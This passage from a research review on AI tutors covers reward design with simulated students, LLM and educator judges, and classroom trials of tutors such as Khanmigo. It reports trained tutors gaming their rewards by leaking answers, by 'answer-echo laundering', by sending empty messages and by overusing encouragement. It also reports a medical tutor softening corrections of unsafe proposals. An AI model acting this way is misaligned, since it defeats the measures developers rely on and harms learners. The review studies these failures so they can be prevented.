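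The version with rules scored low partly because the program enforced one of the three conditions, the demand rule. That version broke the demand condition 6% of the time, compared with 39% for the mastery-only tutor, and the two were close on the other two conditions. Olukola and Rahimi also point out that a tutor can satisfy a minimum-demand rule without teaching, by setting hard exercises on material the student has already mastered.

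The simulator's assumptions determine much of the result. The researchers assumed that encouragement teaches nothing and engages students most, so a tutor rewarded for engagement was bound to favour it. They call this a worst case, because encouragement may keep a struggling pupil working and so help them learn. We can't estimate from the simulation how often a real tutor would overuse encouragement, but it shows that adding the true goal to a reward may not stop a tutor from exploiting a proxy that remains in it.

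Even within the simulation, the evidence of lost learning is weak. The differences in mastery between the version with rules and the others were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and struggling students fully mastered no concepts under any of the four rewards.

### Solving the tutored problem

A developer could reward the tutor for the student's correct answers instead of for engagement. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, with a system that later papers call TutorRL. The tutor, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student, Llama 3.1 8B, discussed maths problems that the student could solve alone between 1% and 60% of the time. After each conversation, the student attempted the same problem several times with the whole conversation still in its context.

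This makes telling the student the answer an excellent strategy. To discourage it, LLM judges read each conversation and rejected it if the tutor gave away the solution or was otherwise unhelpful. The reward was

share of correct attempts − λ, if any judge rejected the conversation,

and simply the share of correct attempts if all of them accepted it. Suppose a student who has been told the answer gets it right 95% of the time, while one who gets hints gets it right 60% of the time. Telling then earns more whenever λ is below 0.35. The right penalty depends on how much better telling works than hinting, which varies between problems and students.

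The researchers trained a separate tutor for each of several values of λ. A judge from a different model family then measured how often each tutor leaked the solution on 500 new problems.

| Penalty λ | Rise in student's solve rate (points) | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
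| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training with no penalty tripled both the rise in the solve rate and the leaks. Tutors trained with a low penalty also gave answers away in a less obvious way, by asking questions such as "2+3=?" that left the student only a trivial step.

Google's LearnLM 2.0, tested for comparison, had the opposite profile. It leaked the solution in 0.9% of conversations and an automatic rater scored its teaching highest, but it raised the solve rate by only 4.3 points. The researchers suggest that it may withhold too much when a student needs direct help. Another possibility is that it teaches things that retrying the same problem does not measure. The study has no results from real students, so nobody can say which row of the table is best for learning.

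He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinTutor-R1*, encountered the same problem in medicine. Their tutor leads a group of simulated medical students discussing a patient. When an early reward emphasised whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, the tutor announced the diagnosis too soon, so the students had no need to examine the evidence. When the reward emphasised friendliness, the tutor sometimes softened or skipped a correction after a student proposed something dangerous, much like the sycophancy of models trained to sound warm. The paper does not report how often either behaviour occurred.

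The final reward scored the structure of each reply, its analysis of the students and its medical accuracy. It also included a veto, which gave −15 to any reply that was medically wrong, unsafe or badly structured, however good it was otherwise. The veto applied to between 8% and 12% of replies early in training and to fewer than 2% later. In a version trained without the veto, the safety score given by an LLM judge fell from 8.26 to 6.92 out of 10. The scores for teaching strategy and for managing the group fell by 0.03 or less, so anyone tracking only those two scores would have missed the decline in safety.

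### Rewards with many criteria

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a maths tutor for eight qualities, including accuracy, withholding the answer, managing the student's mental workload and emotional support. If the tutor leaves a conversation incomplete, it earns no reward for any of them.

Training responds to differences between conversations, so if the eight scores are simply added together, the one that varies most can dominate the total. Chang and colleagues therefore put the scores on a common scale before averaging them. They first round each score to one of five levels, because rescaling would otherwise magnify tiny differences in a score that hardly varies. After training, their tutor scored 76.5 for withholding answers, up from 41.1, and averaged 84.2 over all eight qualities, up from 69.1. These scores came from a separate model but covered the same eight qualities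 as the reward.

In *TACT*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor for learners of English. It practised by writing the next reply in real tutoring chats, rather than by teaching simulated students. The reward combined a judge's scores for five qualities with terms for strategy and format, and subtracted a full point if the reply leaked the answer or helped too much. On 78 test conversations, the number of replies with either fault fell from 27 to 2. Yang and colleagues caution that their test measures the same qualities as the reward, and that a good next reply is not the same as long-term learning.

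### Testing the student on a new problem

Two members of the TutorRL team later argued that its penalty needed careful balancing only because the test was wrong. If students retake the problem they have just discussed, with the tutor's messages still in view, a tutor that gives away the answer will always appear to have taught them. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) changed the test in *The Assistance Dilemma*. The title refers to the problem every tutor faces of giving enough help to keep the student from getting stuck, but not so much that the student has nothing left to do. They call the resulting tutors Eduardo.

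Their version tests the student on a problem the tutor has not discussed. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 8,671 maths problems with new numbers or a new story but the same solution method. In one pair, the first problem is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and the second is to find the same sum for 34,034. A student who has only been told that the first answer is 53 has no advantage on the second, whose answer is 50.

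Before the test, the researchers also use a program to replace each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)", leaving the student's messages in place. The tutor's explanations can then help only if they led the student to write something useful.

The student, again Llama 3.1 8B, attempts the new problem 16 times with no tutoring and 16 times after the conversation. Its learning gain is

(share correct after − share correct before) ÷ (1 − share correct before).

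If the simulated student solves the problem in 4 of 16 attempts before tutoring and 10 of 16 after, the gain is (0.625 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.5, or half of the possible improvement. Dividing by the possible improvement avoids lowering the tutor's reward merely because the student was already fairly good. If the student gets worse, the gain is the share solved after tutoring minus the share solved before, with no division.

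Finally, a conversation must pass two gates before the gain counts. An LLM judge votes three times on each, and the majority decides.

- The correctness gate rejects a conversation if the tutor says something false, confirms a wrong step, leaves a student's mistake standing or gets the student to repeat dictated words.
- The handover gate rejects it if the tutor states the final answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaves only arithmetic to do. Phrasing the key step as a question does not excuse it.

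A conversation that fails either gate earns a reward of −0.2, however much the student learned. A conversation that passes both earns a reward equal to the student's learning gain, reduced if the tutor's messages or private reasoning ran long. TutorRL needed a penalty large enough to outweigh the benefit of telling the student the answer. In this setup telling was supposed to bring no benefit, so Macina and colleagues could use the same small penalty for four models with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

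### Why learning gain did not stop answer handover

To test each part of the design, Macina and colleagues retrained their smallest model with one part missing at a time. The last column of the table shows how often an automatic scorer rated the tutor's reply higher than a human teacher's at the same point in a MathDial conversation.

| Training | Learning gain | Conversations with handover | Preferred to human teacher |
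|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without the new problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

Without the gates, the tutor handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, almost twice as often as with them, and the student's gain was practically the same. (The 13% in the last row is unreliable, because that tutor often ran out of space and sent the student a blank message.)

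Macina and colleagues' explanation is that the new test removes the advantage of telling students the answer but doesn't penalise it. Language models already tend to give answers before tutor training, and if telling is rewarded as much as guiding, training gives them no incentive to drop the habit. TutorRL with no penalty was different because its reward pushed the tutor towards telling. The 61% is therefore better described as an existing habit that the reward didn't correct than as reward hacking.

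Some tutors hacked the reward during development. They told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which moved the tutor's content into messages that the program did not hide. The researchers call this "answer-echo laundering". The rule against dictated words targets this trick.

The comparison uses one training run per version, at one model size. The difference in how often the versions handed over the solution is far larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test problems, but another run might produce a somewhat different gap. With both gates, the smallest tutor still handed over the solution in 31% of conversations. The largest did so in 9%, the same as before training.

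Handover rates also depend heavily on the definition. The Qwen model that TutorRL started from leaked the solution in 29% of conversations in the earlier study but had a handover rate of 93% here, probably in large part because the newer definition also counts naming the method too soon. A trained TutorRL tutor scored 83% on the new measure, so its training may have taught it to avoid stating answers more than to avoid doing the student's thinking.

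The simulated gain is also a weak way to rank tutors. All the competent ones scored between 0.19 and 0.29, and even the two that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations scored 0.13 and 0.14. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model was almost an accidental control, because its private reasoning used up so much space that 70% of its messages reached the student blank. The student still gained 0.10. Apparently the student model improves considerably just by attempting a problem several times and rereading its own work. Macina and colleagues noticed that some tutors exploited this by sending messages with no content. A comparison with a tutor that only says "go on" would show how much of the gain comes from tutoring.

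### Results on other benchmarks

Because the learning gain is such weak evidence of quality, Macina and colleagues base their claims about quality on tests that were not part of the reward. On MathDial, training raised the share of replies preferred to the human teacher's from 30% to 78% for the smallest model and from 82% to 89% for the largest. The smallest model may have improved partly because it learned to finish its replies. The 14-billion-parameter model barely changed. On conversations with real pupils from Eedi, the largest model's share fell from 84% to 82%.

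They also used TutorMoments, Ai2's test of whether a tutor supports a student and pushes for more at the right times. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Tutor and prompt | Support | Avoiding too much help | Rigour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Eduardo, plain prompt | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain prompt | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Largest Eduardo, prompt with rubric | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompt with rubric | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

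With a plain prompt, Eduardo was better than Claude at supporting students and at not helping too much. When the prompt explained the scoring rubric, Claude improved much more than Eduardo and ended well ahead on rigour. Training was therefore a good way to get decent tutoring from a small model without detailed instructions, but a large model with those instructions did better. Eduardo's practical advantage is that it is cheaper to run, since it used less than a fifth as much private reasoning as Claude did with the rubric.

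### The disappearance of independent work

In the TutorMoments conversations, training reduced explanations from 18.5% of the largest model's moves to 3.9%, and supplied answers from 15.5% to 2.2%. These declines are expected, because the gates penalise much of this behaviour. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%, and requests for the student to justify something rose from 9.0% to 21.8%.

The rise in requests for justification is more interesting because the reward does not include them. It is consistent with the hidden-words test, in which the tutor benefits when the student writes out reasoning that will be useful on the next problem. But the tutor's training instructions also said that students remember best what they "put into their own words", so the model did not discover the idea on its own.

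The tutor's requests for independent work fell to zero during training. Human tutors often practise support fading, gradually withdrawing help until the student can manage alone. Macina and colleagues think training removed this behaviour because each conversation covers one problem and ends with a test, while the benefit of fading builds up over several problems. A student learning to subtract 17 from 43 might reach 26 every time with a tutor who always asks the right question, but the tutor can find out whether the student could begin 52 − 38 without that question only by stepping back. Training a tutor over a series of problems, with a final test long after the help has stopped, would show whether the explanation is right.

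This loss occurred even though the test correctly measured what the student could do straight after one conversation. The tutor dropped a practice whose value comes later, and a reward based on learning can miss that value if it covers too short a time.

The reward did not account for encouragement either. Affirmations made up 1.7% of the tutor's moves before training and 2.0% after, far from the engagement-driven tutor's share in the first simulation. A discouraged twelve-year-old may stop answering questions without praise, but the simulated students will continue because they are language models.

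### What a simulated student can show about people

The student model's weights are frozen in these experiments, so it does not learn from the conversation as a person would. The gain that Macina and colleagues measure is the effect of having the student's own messages in its context while it attempts the next problem. A human pupil, by contrast, usually has to remember the method without notes, perhaps weeks later.

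The simulated student's mistakes also differ from many that pupils make. Macina and colleagues did not tell the model to act confused, so its errors are genuine, which is an advantage over role-play. But a model that solves a problem in 4 of 16 attempts can already solve it, just not reliably. The pupil who writes 34 for 43 − 17 is following a wrong rule and will probably make the same mistake on every problem of this kind. A tutor could raise the model's success rate by getting it to work more carefully, but that would not correct the pupil's rule.

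The usual alternative is to instruct a capable model to play a weak student. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "competence paradox", in which developers train a model to be broadly capable and then ask it to show partial knowledge. The model's fluent language can hide that it isn't learning, or failing, as a student would.

In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how closely simulated students match real pupils. They had a model write each pupil turn in 382 maths conversations between human tutors and middle school pupils on Eedi, then compared the model's version with what the pupil had written. One method gave GPT-4.1 the student instructions from TutorRL almost unchanged. Others trained a Llama model on real conversations.

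| Simulated student | Same type of reply as the pupil | Right or wrong when the pupil was | Same error as the pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with TutorRL's instructions | 50% | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on real conversations | 67% | 57% | 7% |
| The same, then trained on realism scores | 68% | 58% | 5% |

The last column counts only turns in which the pupil made an error. Matching the exact error is a very demanding test, because two real pupils at the same point in a conversation would often make different mistakes. The 2% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often real pupils' errors match each other. But training on real conversations tripled the figure, so instructions alone clearly don't capture something about how pupils make mistakes.

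For the model in the last row, the researchers averaged seven measures of realism and trained the model to prefer replies with a higher average. The average rose, but the share of matching errors fell slightly, both for this model and for a smaller one. That fall matters because a tutor most needs to practise on errors. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend that human experts check any simulated student trained on automatic scores.

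*StudentSim* (2026) summarises research in which teachers find simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat, too sophisticated in their language and inconsistent from one turn to the next. A tutor that trains on such students never learns that a sixth question in a row can make a student bored or give up, because none of them does either. This could bias training towards withholding help, the opposite of the fault that the handover gate was meant to fix.

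Simulated students may also be too easy to correct. He et al. planted errors in their simulated medical students and counted a success when the student admitted the error and revised it in the next turn. Their tutor succeeded 88.5% of the time. Language models tend to agree with people, so a real trainee who is sure of a diagnosis might not concede so quickly.

These faults do more damage when the same simulator both trains and tests a tutor. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* warns that a tutor can adapt to patterns of interaction, or rates of learning, that do not occur in real students. The test then rewards that adaptation. Macina and colleagues reduced this risk by using a different model as the student on TutorMoments. Their tutor's good results there show that its behaviour carries over to another simulated student, but both students are language models and may be unrealistic in the same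 ways.

Simulated students are more reliable for finding faults in a reward than for proving that a tutor works. Without a penalty, TutorRL learned to give away solutions because Llama could copy an answer that was still on the screen, and a pupil could do so just as easily. A developer can use simulations to reject such a reward in a few hours, before any child uses the tutor. A high simulated gain is weaker evidence that a tutor works, since it may depend on how language models reread their notes. Researchers could test this by having pupils work on the same problems with each of several tutors whose simulated gains differ clearly, then checking whether the tutors rank in the same order by pupils' gains.

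## What judges and students rate highly, and what students learn

Developers often ask educators or an LLM judge which tutor teaches better, instead of testing students. Unlike a politeness score, these ratings can take into account everything in a conversation, but raters often disagree about the same conversation, and few studies have compared their ratings with what students learned. In trials that did test students, neither high scores during practice nor students' confidence was a reliable sign of learning.

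### Educators as judges

In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 35 people with teaching experience compared human tutors with an AI tutor on 210 maths word problems. The human conversations came from MathDial. The AI tutor, MWPTutor, runs on GPT-4 inside a program that guides each message and guards against incorrect feedback. The human and AI tutors taught the same simulated student.

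Five educators read the first five turns of each pair of conversations side by side, without knowing that an AI was involved. For each of four qualities, they chose the better tutor or called it a tie. In the table, a tie counts as half a vote for each tutor. Scaffolding means helping students reach the solution themselves. The last column gives the educators' agreement as a kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

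| Quality | Votes for the AI tutor | Agreement between educators |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 56.5% | 0.25 |
| Conciseness | 55.5% | 0.11 |
| Scaffolding | 55.5% | 0.17 |
| Engagement | 52.5% | 0.22 |

The AI tutor's lead was small, though statistically significant for every quality except engagement. A small lead can be consistent with the figure in the paper's abstract, that 80% of the educators preferred the AI tutor's empathy more often than the human tutors', because each of those educators may have preferred it only slightly more often.

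The same educator's votes on the four different qualities agreed more than different educators' votes on the same quality, which suggests that a general impression of each conversation influenced all four votes. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that spelling and grammar mistakes made the human tutors look less engaging, although these have little to do with how well someone explains a problem.

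The educators also could not see the student's original solution, which MWPTutor either continued from or set aside to start again. MWPTutor led the human tutor on engagement by an average of 1.42 votes out of five when it continued from that solution, but trailed by 0.84 when it started again. The researchers think the educators saw no reason for a fresh start and took it as a failure to engage with the student's work.

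Five turns were also too few to show how much of the answer a tutor would eventually give away. Across 45 of the problems, the human tutors told students part of the solution 40 times, while MWPTutor never did. Much of this probably happened after the fifth turn, so the educators could not see it.

The scaffolding votes are the hardest to interpret. MathDial's human tutors had labelled the purpose of each message as they wrote it, and two of the labels describe scaffolding. The AI tutor led on scaffolding by 0.18 votes when one of the human tutor's messages had such a label, and by 1.28 when three did. (It led by even more when none did, but there were only seven such conversations.) Pal Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the human tutors intended to scaffold but did it poorly. Another possibility is that three probing questions in a row look like slow progress to someone reading only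 the beginning of the conversation. No real student took part, so the study cannot show which explanation is right.

*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025) reports a larger comparison of this kind, run by Google. In it, 189 educators played learners, each talking to two AI models in turn, and 206 experts judged which model better supported the learner's goals. Educators can imitate a confused pupil more realistically than a language model can. Because they usually know the material already, though, their conversations can show which model experts prefer but not which one teaches a beginner more.

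### Language models as judges

Pal Chowdhury and colleagues also had three language models (GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1) judge each of the 210 pairs twice, reversing the order the second time. The researchers recorded a tie if a model's answer changed. All three models overwhelmingly favoured the AI tutor on all four qualities, perhaps because language models tend to prefer text written by language models.

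The LLM judges and the educators therefore picked the same winner overall, but their scores for individual pairs were only weakly related. A developer choosing between these two tutors would have reached the same decision using either group's scores. But a developer who used an LLM judge's score as a reward would be relying on its rating of each conversation, and training would push the tutor towards whatever the judge rates highly and educators don't.

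LLM judges can do better with a more specific rubric. *ExplainRoute* (2026) tests programming tutors that are meant to guide students without giving them the answer. Three teaching assistants from an introductory Java course rated 200 replies using the same five-part rubric and information as an LLM judge. The assistants and the judge largely agreed on how to rank the versions of the tutor, but they differed in leniency, and the assistants' agreement with one another was only fair. A difference in leniency does little harm when a developer is ranking tutors, but it matters if a tutor has to reach a minimum score before release.

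One of the tutor's replies withheld the answer and gave the student a clear next step, but the teaching assistants were more doubtful that it had correctly identified what the student misunderstood. A tutor can withhold the answer and still guide the student towards the wrong problem, and a developer may not notice this if a judge gives only one score for helpfulness.

Even an accurate measure of how a tutor helps may be a poor guide to how much students learn. Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, developed a five-level scale of how directly a reply helps a student complete a task, and validated it against human annotations. They applied it to 14,637 replies that language models gave to 203 students in a university course on AI. A reply's level on the scale was related to what the student did next in the conversation. But the levels added little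 to predictions of students' scores on three later exams when those predictions already included earlier achievement and behaviour in the conversations.

The amount of help may still matter. More than 95% of the replies were categorised as "Explaining" or "Solving", so the data contain little information about students whose tutors mostly gave hints. Comparing hints with fuller help needs an experiment in which some students get a tutor that withholds solutions.

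### Practice scores and exam scores

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) reports an experiment on AI tutoring with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), describes the design and the instructions given to each tutor.

Each class had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without notes or a computer. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. Independent graders marked the practice work and the exam, and both counted towards students' grades.

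The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some students had only their notes and textbook. Others also had a plain tutor, which was GPT-4 given the current problem and told to help the student solve it. The rest had a guarded tutor, which used the same model but was given the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, and was told to give hints instead of the full solution. Each tutor's score in the table is its estimated effect added to the average score of students without AI.

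| Condition during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain tutor | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Compared with having no AI, the plain tutor raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores, where its effect probably lay between −3 and +2 percentage points. A school that chose between the tutors by practice scores would have picked the guarded one, which did no measurable harm. But a school that used practice scores to choose between the plain tutor and no AI would have picked the tutor, even though it lowered exam scores.

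Practice scores were a misleading measure of learning because they also reflected the tutor's help, which students didn't have in the exam. When researchers sent the plain tutor the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it usually replied with a solution. The guarded tutor rarely did, but it was instructed to confirm whether an answer was correct, so a student could keep trying answers until one was confirmed.

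The plain tutor gave the right answer to the practice problems only 51% of the time. Most of its errors were in the method and a few were in arithmetic. The arithmetic errors should have been easier for students to catch, but both kinds lowered practice scores by about the same amount, which suggests that many students were copying the answers without checking them.

Bastani and colleagues then asked whether students did worse in the exam because the tutor had taught them wrong methods. If so, the harm should have been greatest on exam problems whose practice versions the tutor had often solved by a wrong method, but there was no clear sign of this. They concluded that students had mainly used the tutor as a "crutch" and skipped the work that would have prepared them.

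The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive, because the plain tutor's mistakes could account for some of the harm. For problems that the tutor always answered correctly, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 points instead of 5.4, and it was no longer statistically significant.

The same analysis suggests that practice scores may be even more misleading with today's models, which make far fewer mistakes in school maths. On problems the plain tutor always got right, it raised practice scores by about 36 points, slightly more than the guarded tutor did. A developer looking only at practice scores would then see no reason to prefer the guarded tutor.

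Measures taken from the conversations would have been misleading in a different way. Students sent the guarded tutor more messages, spent 13% longer with it and were much more likely to get through a session without just asking for the answer. By the usual measures of engagement it was a much better tutor, but its students did no better in the exam than those who had worked from a textbook.

### What students believed they had learned

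Students with the plain tutor did worse in the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Students with the guarded tutor believed they had done significantly better, although they had not. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

Like the physics students who felt they learned more from a polished lecture, these students seem to have judged their learning partly by how well the session went. If asked to choose, they would probably have picked the guarded tutor over no tutor, even though the exam results showed no benefit from it.

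A smaller trial also found that students were more satisfied, but the effects on learning were less certain. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan, 2025) describes a trial with 76 students in four Italian high school classes. Half of them, chosen at random, did their English homework as a conversation with GPT-4, while the others did ordinary written exercises. After eight weeks, the GPT-4 group was more satisfied and keener to continue. It learned at least as much overall, and one group of students gained significantly more.

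With fewer than 40 students in each group, a trial like this can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. It may therefore have missed a modest loss or gain in learning, even if the satisfaction result is sound. Students in both groups were also free to use ChatGPT on their own, which could have made the groups more alike.

The survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* describes a similar result for Ruffle&Riley, a tutor in which two AI characters follow a script that teachers can edit. The tutor engaged students more than reading did but gave them no significant advantage in short-term learning.

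### Two trials in ordinary schools

Two randomised trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors in regular maths teaching and found positive effects of very different sizes. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) studied Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of the Gemini app, in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied the exercise platform Khan Academy together with its tutor, Khanmigo, in Tennessee.

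| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 students in grades 7 and 8 | Students below grade level in 18 middle schools |
| Duration | 8 weeks | 2 school years |
| How they used the tutor | In pairs, in lessons planned by their teacher | Alone, by choice, during remedial practice |
| Comparison group | Ordinary maths lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other maths software |
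| Effect on test scores | +0.26 standard deviations | +0.06 to +0.08 standard deviations a year |

Both tutors were designed to guide students instead of giving them answers, so this feature cannot explain the difference. The difference is more likely due to how much students used them. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students spent at least the requested 12 hours on Guided Learning, and some classes spent more than twice as long. Teachers introduced each topic, set the opening questions and led a discussion afterwards.

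In Tennessee, 96% of students sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the typical student ignored it on two thirds of practice days. After making a mistake in an exercise session, the typical student asked for its help only 17% of the time. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

Even excellent replies from Khanmigo could have made little difference to students who rarely read them. Niousha, Smith and colleagues therefore argue in *The Missing Evaluation Axis* that developers should look at what students do with feedback as well as how good it is. An expert who rated only Khanmigo's replies would never see the mistakes that no student asked about.

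The Tennessee gains may not have come from the AI tutor, Khanmigo. Students assigned to the programme practised on Khan Academy for about 30 more minutes a week. Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains per hour of practice were similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. They can't rule out some benefit from Khanmigo, because no group in the trial had the exercises without it.

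The Sierra Leone trial also tested a whole package, including the tutor, lesson plans, paired work and class discussion. Training alone can't explain the result, because teachers in the comparison classes had the same training. But no group used the new lesson format without Gemini, so the trial doesn't show how much the AI added.

The 95% confidence interval for the Sierra Leone effect is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. The benefit rose by about 0.2 for each standard deviation in students' starting level, so a student who began one standard deviation below average would be expected to gain only about 0.06. That is close to the result in Tennessee, where all the students in the remedial sessions were behind. Part of the gap between the two trials may therefore come from who took part, though the match could be a coincidence.

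The alternatives available to students also differed. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, while the comparison students in Tennessee already had small remedial groups and often practice software. The same tutor would probably look better in Sierra Leone than in Tennessee, even if it taught equally well in both.

Other trials that Oreopoulos and Low summarise also had favourable results. On a test straight afterwards, Harvard undergraduates had learned roughly twice as much from a tutor built for their physics course as from an active-learning class. In Ghana, two sessions a week with a maths tutor on WhatsApp raised students' growth scores by about 0.36 standard deviations. In the British trial of LearnLM, students did at least as well with the AI as with human tutors alone, but a human expert checked each AI message before the student saw it.

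### Can these trials test tone or wording?

None of these trials isolates the effect of a style feature. The Turkish experiment comes closest to comparing two versions of one tutor, but the tutors' instructions differed in many ways. The guarded tutor had the correct solution, asked students to show their work and gave hints in small steps. Unlike the plain tutor, it was also told to be "encouraging" and to let students know they could solve the problem. Any effect of encouragement therefore can't be separated from the effects of the other differences.

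Experiments can isolate one feature of a tutor. The survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* describes a five-month high school trial that varied how the system chose the next practice problem. Students whose problems adapted to their progress did better in an unaided final exam than students who followed a fixed sequence. The survey also cites a 2026 study by Worden and colleagues, which found that the length and emotional framing of feedback changed students' experience. Students can have a better experience without learning more, as the Turkish students' confidence showed.

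The classroom study of polite and direct hints is still the most direct evidence in this area on the effect of wording alone. It found no overall difference in learning, but its 132 students were too few to rule out a small effect. It also used an older kind of software tutor. People had written all its hints in advance, so it could not become vague when instructed to be courteous.

A trial of an AI tutor's tone would have to be much larger than *StudentBench*, which needed about 250 students in each group to detect a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. The number required grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting 0.06, the lower estimate for a year of the whole Tennessee programme, would take

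250 × (0.25 ÷ 0.06)² ≈ 4,300

students in each group. A change of tone alone could easily have a smaller effect than that. Adjusting for earlier test scores would reduce the number, while randomising whole classes would increase it. A company with millions of users could assign two tones at random within its product, but it would still need to test those students without the tutor.

### How rarely studies test lasting learning

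Most research on AI tutors stops well before such a test. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* classified 88 studies by the strongest evidence each gave about learners.

| Evidence | Studies that reached at least this level |
|---|---|
| Quality of the teaching, as judged from conversations | 76 |
| Effect on a later task or on behaviour in the conversation | 27 |
| Learning gain in real students | 10 |
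| Transfer to new material, or learning retained after a delay | 1 |

Some of the 88 studies had no reason to test students, for example because they only evaluated an LLM judge. But even among the 34 that reported a result for the learner or the task, only 10 measured human learning and only one measured transfer or delayed retention.

Delayed tests matter because help that improves students' work today can result in less learning. In the Turkish trial, the difference appeared within a single session, as soon as students had to work without the tutor. Other effects may take longer to appear. A student who struggles with a tutor's questions could do worse today but remember more next month, and an immediate exam would make that tutor look worse.

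Transfer, the ability to apply knowledge to new problems, can also differ from performance during a lesson. Vanzo and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which students who learned with GPT were significantly worse at transfer than students who had worked with people, even though brain recordings had shown more cognitive activity in the GPT group.

Oreopoulos and Low also describe a small companion experiment in one Tennessee class, which randomly varied whether students had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. AI help made students more accurate on the next question, which is close to the measure that Khanmigo's team ranks highest when improving the product. On a short test a week later, the estimated benefit was positive but small, and too imprecise to show whether the improvement had lasted.

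## What the cases share and which remedies help

In five of the eight cases below, someone trained a model towards a proxy. In the other three (the filmed lectures, the replies to maths errors and the Turkish classrooms), nobody optimised anything, so the last column gives the variant of Goodhart's law that would probably apply if someone did.

| Case | Proxy | Optimisation | Measure of quality | Result | Likely variant |
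|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filmed lectures | Student ratings | None | Test straight afterwards | Ratings of lively lectures barely fell as content shrank | Regressional |
| Replies to maths errors | Politeness, varied vocabulary | None | Annotators' scores | Politer replies scored slightly lower, more varied ones higher | Causal |
| Warm assistants | Warm wording | Fine-tuning | Factual accuracy | More errors, though warmth may not be the only cause | None fits well |
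| Simplified abstracts | Readability formula | Reinforcement learning | Researchers' reading of the text | Lost content, irrelevant endings | Extremal |
| Legal answers | Citations, jargon, length | Reinforcement learning | Correct yes-or-no answers | Few replies gave an answer | Extremal |
| Lesson plans | Teaching rubric | Fine-tuning on top-scoring plans | Educators' ratings | Repetitive plans, lower ratings | Extremal |
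| Simulated students | Engagement, or solving the tutored problem | Reinforcement learning | Simulated mastery, leaked solutions | Too much encouragement, or answers given away | Causal |
| Turkish classrooms | Practice scores | None | Exam without help | Plain tutor raised practice scores and lowered exam scores | Causal |

The warmth experiment fits Goodhart's law badly because nobody selected replies by a score. The harm looks more like a side effect of the new style. No trained model in the table clearly shows the adversarial variant. The best candidates for that variant are lecturers who raise grades to improve their ratings, since they have interests of their own.

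Only the lecture and classroom studies tested what people learned, and neither optimised a proxy. Three theoretical results help fill this gap by identifying the conditions under which optimising a proxy does harm.

### Rewards that draw effort from unmeasured tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how an employer should pay a worker with several tasks, some of which are hard to measure. One example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of what the tests cover. The paper also mentions a human case of answer handover, in which a South Carolina teacher gave students answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve a performance rating.

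In their model, a teacher divides effort between a measured task (basic skills) and an unmeasured one (higher-order thinking). The teacher earns a fixed wage plus α for each unit of measured performance. If the measurement is exact and the teacher does some of both tasks, the best α for the employer is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂).

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much harder extra effort on one task becomes for the teacher as effort on the other increases. C₂₂ is how quickly extra effort on the unmeasured task becomes harder as the teacher does more of it. Noise in the measurement lowers the best α further if the teacher dislikes risk.

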